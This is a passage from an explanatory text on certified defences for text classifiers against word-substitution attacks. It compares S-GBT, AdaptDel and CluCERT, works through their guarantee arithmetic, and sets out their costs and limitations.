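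They report "certified" accuracy, but the figures measure how often the classifier withstood three particular attacks of this kind. The largest reported improvement was against a search called PSO. On Yahoo Answers, a CNN trained with S-GBT withstood this attack on 90.7% of questions, compared with 67.3% for the earlier method. These percentages cover only questions the model classified correctly before the attack, and S-GBT lowered ordinary accuracy from 72.8% to 63.3%. As a share of all questions, the figures are about 57% and 49%, so the gain shrinks from 23 points to 8. The method covers only CNNs and LSTMs, and only replacements that leave the number of words unchanged.

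Voting can protect larger models. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) classifies many copies of a text, each with words randomly deleted, and takes the most common label. Suppose each copy of a 200-word article keeps each word with 10% probability, and 90% of the copies are labelled World. If an attacker replaces four words, only 34% of the copies contain any of them, so at least 56% must still be labelled World, and it remains the most common label. With five replacements, the guaranteed share falls to 49%, which is less than half, so the guarantee fails.

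The same reasoning covers inserted and deleted words, so a guarantee for even one change would cover the insertion of "strain". AdaptDel deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, which can usually lose more without becoming unclear. Compared with earlier voting methods, it increased the average number of guaranteed changes by more than 50%, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most two points. It needs 1,000 classifier runs for each prediction and another 4,000 to calculate the guarantee.

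*CluCERT* (2025) applies voting to large language models, using copies of the input in which some words are masked and replaced with similar ones. Voting requires only predicted labels, so in principle an owner could use it with a commercial model that doesn't return log probabilities, but would have to pay to classify every copy.

These guarantees protect the prediction, unlike the EnsembleSHAP guarantee, which concerns whether the explanation reveals the altered words. They depend on what counts as a small change. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits only approximates similarity of meaning. Replacing "great" with "awful" is a single edit, so a guarantee against any one change can force the classifier to give a review and its opposite the same label. A guarantee limited to synonyms largely avoids this problem, but doesn't cover misspellings or inserted words such as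 "strain".
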